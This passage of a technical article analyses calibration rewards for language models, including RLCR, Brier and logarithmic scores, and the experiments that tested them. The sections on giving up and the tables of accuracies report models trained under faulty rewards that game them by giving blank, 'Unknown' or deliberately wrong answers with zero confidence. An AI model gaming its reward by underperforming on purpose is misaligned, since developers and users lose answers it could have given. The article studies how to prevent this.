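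The two-outcome score has a level expected-score curve but still rewards a forecaster for learning. It removes only the loss due to chance, so not knowing the probability still lowers her expected score. The earlier result that a level curve gives her no reason to learn applies to scores based on one outcome. Suppose the probability is either 80% or 20%, and she does not know which. If she reports 50%, her expected score is −0.3² = −0.09. If she learns which it is and reports it, her expected score is zero. Learning is therefore worth 0.09, the same as under the ordinary Brier rule.

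This also means some incentive to steer can return. Boeken and colleagues assume the forecaster knows how the world will respond to her report. If she does not, she expects a better score on an event she knows has a 50% probability than on one whose probability might be either 20% or 80%. She may then try to steer people towards actions she understands, even if these actions are worse for them.

The main practical requirement is a repeated outcome. A hospital may have one when many similar patients receive the same risk estimate and their doctors respond in the same way. A developer can create one in a simulation by publishing the same forecast twice from the same starting conditions. A particular election or bank run happens only once. Last year's election can't serve as a repeat of this year's, because the voters, the candidates and the effect of the forecast have all changed.

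The repetitions must also be independent. Treating two branches of the same bank as two outcomes would not work, because a panic at one would spread to the other. If the two outcomes have a correlation of c, the expected score is

−(r − p)² − c × p(1 − p)

A correlation of 0.3 restores 30% of the entropy term, and when the two outcomes are always the same, the score is the Brier score. In the bank example, at a correlation of about 0.075, falsely reporting that a run is certain scores as well as honestly reporting 90%. At any higher correlation, it scores better than every honest report. This problem is likely wherever forecasts change outcomes by influencing a crowd, since people who react to the same news also react to each other.

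## Language models scored on confidence in their own answers

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence is forecasting whether its own answer is correct. Its choice of answer therefore determines the event it forecasts. If asked for the capital of Australia, it can answer "Canberra" or "Sydney" and forecast whether that answer is correct. It can also give an obviously wrong answer, such as "banana", and state a zero probability that it is correct.

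Suppose a language model's best answer to a hard question is 70% likely to be right. Under the Brier score alone, giving that answer with 70% confidence earns −0.21 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the best possible score. Under the logarithmic rule, the two scores are −0.611 and 0. An answer certain to be right, given with 100% confidence, would also earn 0, but the model may not have one for a hard question, and it can always give a wrong answer.

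A common training method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, avoids this by ignoring confidence. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so it does best by always guessing, and claiming to be certain never lowers its reward.

Training on the Brier score alone would reward a model for giving up, even if it did so only by chance. In a typical set-up, the model produces a few dozen responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. If most responses are honest attempts averaging −0.21 and one is a blank answer with a confidence of 0, the blank answer scores 0 and so becomes more likely.

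### Correctness minus the Brier loss

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two rewards in a method they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states a confidence q, it earns

Reward if the answer is correct = 1 − (1 − q)²

Reward if it is not = −q²

For an answer with a probability p of being correct, this gives

**Expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²**

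This is the Brier score plus 1 point for a correct answer, whatever the stated confidence, a combination that gave the same p² curve in the early theory. An honest answer now has an expected score of 0.49 if it is 70% likely to be right and 0.16 if it is 40% likely, while a deliberately wrong answer still scores 0.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct. It also proves that, among answers with honest confidences, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be correct. Both results follow from the formula, since its last term is zero only when q = p and p² increases with p.

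The probability here reflects the model's own uncertainty, because an answer to a factual question is already right or wrong. The theorem identifies the best response under the reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. An answer counts as correct if the grader accepts it. If a vague answer has a 95% chance of passing and a precise one has 70%, the expected reward under RLCR is 0.41 higher for the vague one. The plain correctness reward also favours the vague answer, but by only 0.25.

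### How large the correctness reward must be

The slope of the expected reward under honest reporting is again the forecaster's stake in the outcome, here the reward for a correct answer minus the reward for a wrong one. The most likely answer is therefore guaranteed to have the highest expected reward only if the reward for a correct answer is at least as large as the reward for a wrong one at every level of confidence.

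Under a proper rule, the gap between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer given with the same confidence never shrinks as confidence rises, so it is smallest at a confidence of 0. Under RLCR, a correct answer with a confidence of 0 receives 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong one also receives 0. The correctness reward is therefore just large enough to ensure that a correct answer never receives less than a wrong one given with the same confidence.

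If a developer gives the Brier loss a weight of w, the expected honest reward is

p − w·p(1 − p)

The expected score has a slope of 1 − w at p = 0, so it rises throughout only if w is at most 1. With a weight of 2, the expected score is 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between 0 and ½. If a model's best answer is 40% likely to be right, the expected score is −0.08 for giving that answer and 0 for giving a deliberately wrong one. For any weight above 1, a deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected score whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below 1 − 1/w.

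Replacing the Brier loss with the logarithmic loss gives an expected reward of p − H(p), where p is the probability that the answer is right and H is the Shannon entropy. This is negative when p is below about 0.648. If the model's best answer is 60% likely to be right, giving it with honest confidence has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. Below about 27%, the expected reward falls as p rises, so a 5% guess scores better on average (−0.149) than a 20% guess (−0.300).

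No finite correctness reward completely fixes the logarithmic version, because a correct answer with a confidence of 0 incurs an infinite loss. Damani and colleagues conclude that the scoring rule has to be bounded. A bounded rule guarantees only that some correctness reward is large enough. A particular reward may still be too small, as the example of doubling the Brier loss shows. An unbounded rule can be harmless in practice. If the logarithmic score has a weight of one-tenth, giving up has the higher expected reward only when the best answer has less than about a one in 8,000 chance of being right.

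The table compares these rewards. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 in every row.

| Reward | Expected honest reward | Best answer 40% likely | Best answer 60% likely | Giving up pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | −p(1 − p) | −0.24 | −0.24 | 100% |
| Logarithmic score only | −H(p) | −0.673 | −0.673 | 100% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss (RLCR) | p² | 0.16 | 0.36 | Never |
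| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 2p² − p | −0.08 | 0.12 | 50% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | p − H(p) | −0.273 | −0.073 | 65% |

### Does RLCR work in practice?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked needed information. They compared RLCR with the plain correctness reward and with a two-model system, in which a separate classifier judged the answers of the correctness-trained model.

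Their main measure of honesty was *calibration error*. They sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA Brier loss | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other data sets | Calibration error on six other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
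| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with RLCR barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated calibration error. The model trained for correctness had a Brier loss of 0.37, the same as its share of wrong answers, because its stated confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer.

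Most of RLCR's improvement came from removing this overconfidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always reported 62.1% would have a Brier loss of 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. In Murphy's terms, reliability improved greatly, but resolution was still modest. The RLCR model reported higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time.

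In a second run, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The separate classifier did as well on calibration error and slightly better on Brier loss, but it requires running a second large model. RLCR also improved calibration on HotpotQA with two other starting models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, with accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary training.

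Calibration on unfamiliar data sets was still poor, with an average error of 0.21. On those data sets, the RLCR model's confidences in its own incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

### Models that gave up

Damani and colleagues observed deliberate failure in practice when they took a model they had already trained for accuracy and continued training it on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it achieved a perfect Brier score by giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

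They also tested correctness plus the logarithmic score on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer −1, which was never correct, with a confidence of 0 if it was very unsure. Under the logarithmic version, it gave that answer on nearly every question and had an accuracy of zero. Under RLCR, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. At that accuracy, a prediction with honest confidence has an expected reward of about 0.12 under RLCR and −0.30 under the logarithmic version.

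But on HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse, reaching 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07, both slightly worse than RLCR's results. At that point, models had stopped attempting correct answers only when there was no correctness reward, or in an artificial task whose prompt suggested it.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the same behaviour on ordinary question-answering and mathematics data when training also included a reward for correctness. They trained three small models and sorted the test questions by difficulty. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on their version of HotpotQA, which has paragraphs missing, and on the easiest questions in DeepMath, a mathematics data set.

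| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
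| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

The results largely fit the calculation. Doubling the Brier loss reduced accuracy by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones, where the model's best answer was more often below the 50% threshold. The logarithmic version, which has a higher threshold of 65%, reduced accuracy more. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score to 0.19 almost entirely removed the effect.

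Tan and colleagues also found that some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and that six of the eight responses to one question offered no answer. Another of their models, Qwen 3 (4B), abstained on 6% of hard HotpotQA questions after training on correctness alone, on 53% after training with the doubled Brier loss, and on 66% with the logarithmic version.

Training made a response more common because it earned more reward, and the response was usually an abstention that the grader counted as wrong. These experiments don't show that a model knew the right answer and planned to conceal it. Answering "Unknown" might even seem honest when a paragraph is missing, but the model also stops attempting questions it could often have answered correctly, which is a problem for the developer.

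The results had exceptions. On HotpotQA with all its paragraphs, Qwen 2.5 (3B) lost only about one percentage point of accuracy under either faulty reward. Qwen 3 (4B) did not give up on DeepMath, and Gemma 4 (E2B), the third model, kept its accuracy on the modified HotpotQA under the logarithmic reward. A model can therefore score higher under a faulty reward by giving up, but training does not always lead it to do so. The models in both studies had at most about eight billion parameters, so the results don't show how often larger ones would give up.

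RLCR did not entirely prevent abstention either. Qwen 3 (4B) trained with RLCR abstained on 25% of the hard HotpotQA questions, and its accuracy on them was 18.9%, compared with 21.3% under the correctness reward. One possible reason is that the expected reward, p², is almost flat near zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, given with 5% confidence, has an expected reward only 0.0025 higher than abstaining, compared with 0.05 higher under the correctness reward. The theorem guarantees that answering is better than abstaining, but the difference may be too small to affect training.

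Wrong answers can also come from habits learned in training. In one variant of RLCR, Damani and colleagues showed the model examples of how to analyse its uncertainty, then trained it on mathematics. On other subjects, it often worked out the right answer but wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. The reward gave it no reason to fail on purpose, although the errors look deliberate. A short instruction not to put arbitrary numbers in the field raised accuracy on those subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%, so most of the problem was probably a habit left over from the mathematics training.

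### Other rewards that make trying worthwhile

RLCR's reward can also be interpreted in terms of users' decisions. Suppose each user acts on the model's answer only if the stated confidence is above a personal threshold t. For each user who acts, the model gains 2(1 − t) if the answer is right and loses 2t if it is wrong, so on average it gains only from users whose threshold is below p, the probability that the answer is right. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model reports q, its average reward across users is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, as under RLCR. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward from a uniform range of thresholds in this way. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives a reward of 0 because no user acts on it.

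The same paper has a logarithmic version that avoids the infinite loss. It limits confidence to a range from ε to 1 − ε, subtracts the score that a report of ε would have earned, and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. This amounts to moving Forbes's baseline to ε, the lowest confidence allowed. If ε is 1%, an answer that is 60% likely to be right and is reported with 60% confidence has an expected score of about 0.46, and a wrong answer reported with the minimum confidence scores 0.

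Limiting the range of confidence would not be enough without the other changes. A plain logarithmic score limited to between 1% and 99% gives −0.01 to a deliberately wrong answer stated with 1% confidence, but an average of −0.61 to an honest answer stated with 70% confidence. The subtraction matters because it gives right and wrong answers the same reward at the lowest confidence. Apart from a constant, the finished reward is correctness plus a small multiple of the logarithmic score, like the last row of the table of accuracies. The small multiple weakens the penalty for overconfidence. With a multiple of 0.19, claiming 90% for an answer that is 60% likely to be right lowers the expected reward by 0.059, compared with 0.09 under RLCR.

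Tan and colleagues characterise all the rewards under which a model never gains by giving up, and test several that treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One gives a model that states confidence q a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 60%, claiming 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.25, while claiming 30% lowers it by 0.08. A model that reports its true chance p has an expected reward of p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which rises from 0 to 1 as p does, so failing on purpose cannot increase it.

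Even so, this reward produced only 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53.1% with a reward for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues suggest that the heavy penalty for overconfidence favours low-confidence responses early in training. These are less often correct, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

Some developers will want a model to abstain when its best answer is unlikely to be right. Tan and colleagues propose subtracting from any safe reward the amount that a fixed confidence t would have earned. With RLCR, this changes the expected honest reward to (p − t)², where p is the probability that the answer is right. An abstention that counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns t², so attempting an answer has the higher expected reward only when p is above 2t, although Tan and colleagues describe the threshold as t. A developer who wants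 the model to abstain below 30% would therefore set t to 15%.

*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's reward, which subtracts the Brier loss from correctness, but it uses confidence the model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final response.

### Keeping the event fixed

A developer can also prevent the model from choosing answers to improve its confidence score. Damani and colleagues tried this by starting with a model trained for correctness and applying the Brier reward only to the part of each response that analysed and stated its confidence. Training then no longer reinforced an answer for being easy to score. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, compared with zero when the same reward applied to the whole response.

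The calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. On the other data sets, it was 0.25, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. The confidence reward can't teach the model to answer well, so the developer also has to do that by some other means. *ConfTuner* (2025) similarly trains a model without a reward for correctness, using a version of the Brier loss to teach it to choose the word or number that best expresses its chance of being correct.

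If a question has a short list of possible answers and the developer knows which is right, the model can assign a probability to every option and the developer can score the whole list. Being wrong on purpose no longer helps, because the model is scored on how well it predicts which option is right, and it cannot change which one that is. Suppose the true chances of three options being right are 70%, 20% and 10%. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected summed Brier loss of 0.46, while putting 100% on the least likely option gives 1.80.

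*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses direct scoring of this kind for decisions where the training data contain the right answer. It recommends reinforcement learning only when the developer can observe the result of the model's chosen option but not the results of the others. Direct scoring is also less noisy because it doesn't depend on which option the model happens to pick. Open-ended questions, such as those that ask for a mathematical proof, usually have too many possible answers to list.

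Forecasting questions about public events also avoid the problem. If a developer asks whether a parliament will pass a bill by June, the model reports only a probability, which normally has no effect on the vote. For a bill with a 70% chance of passing, an honest report has an expected Brier score of −0.21, compared with −0.70 for a report of 0%. The model cannot swap the bill for one that is certain to fail, so the developer can use the plain Brier or logarithmic score without a correctness reward.

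The model will still average better scores on bills that are easier to predict, but the entropy cancels out if training compares only responses to the same question. When the model rates its confidence in its own answers, responses to one question can contain different answers with different entropies. The comparison then favours the answer whose correctness is easiest to predict, unless the correctness reward is large enough.
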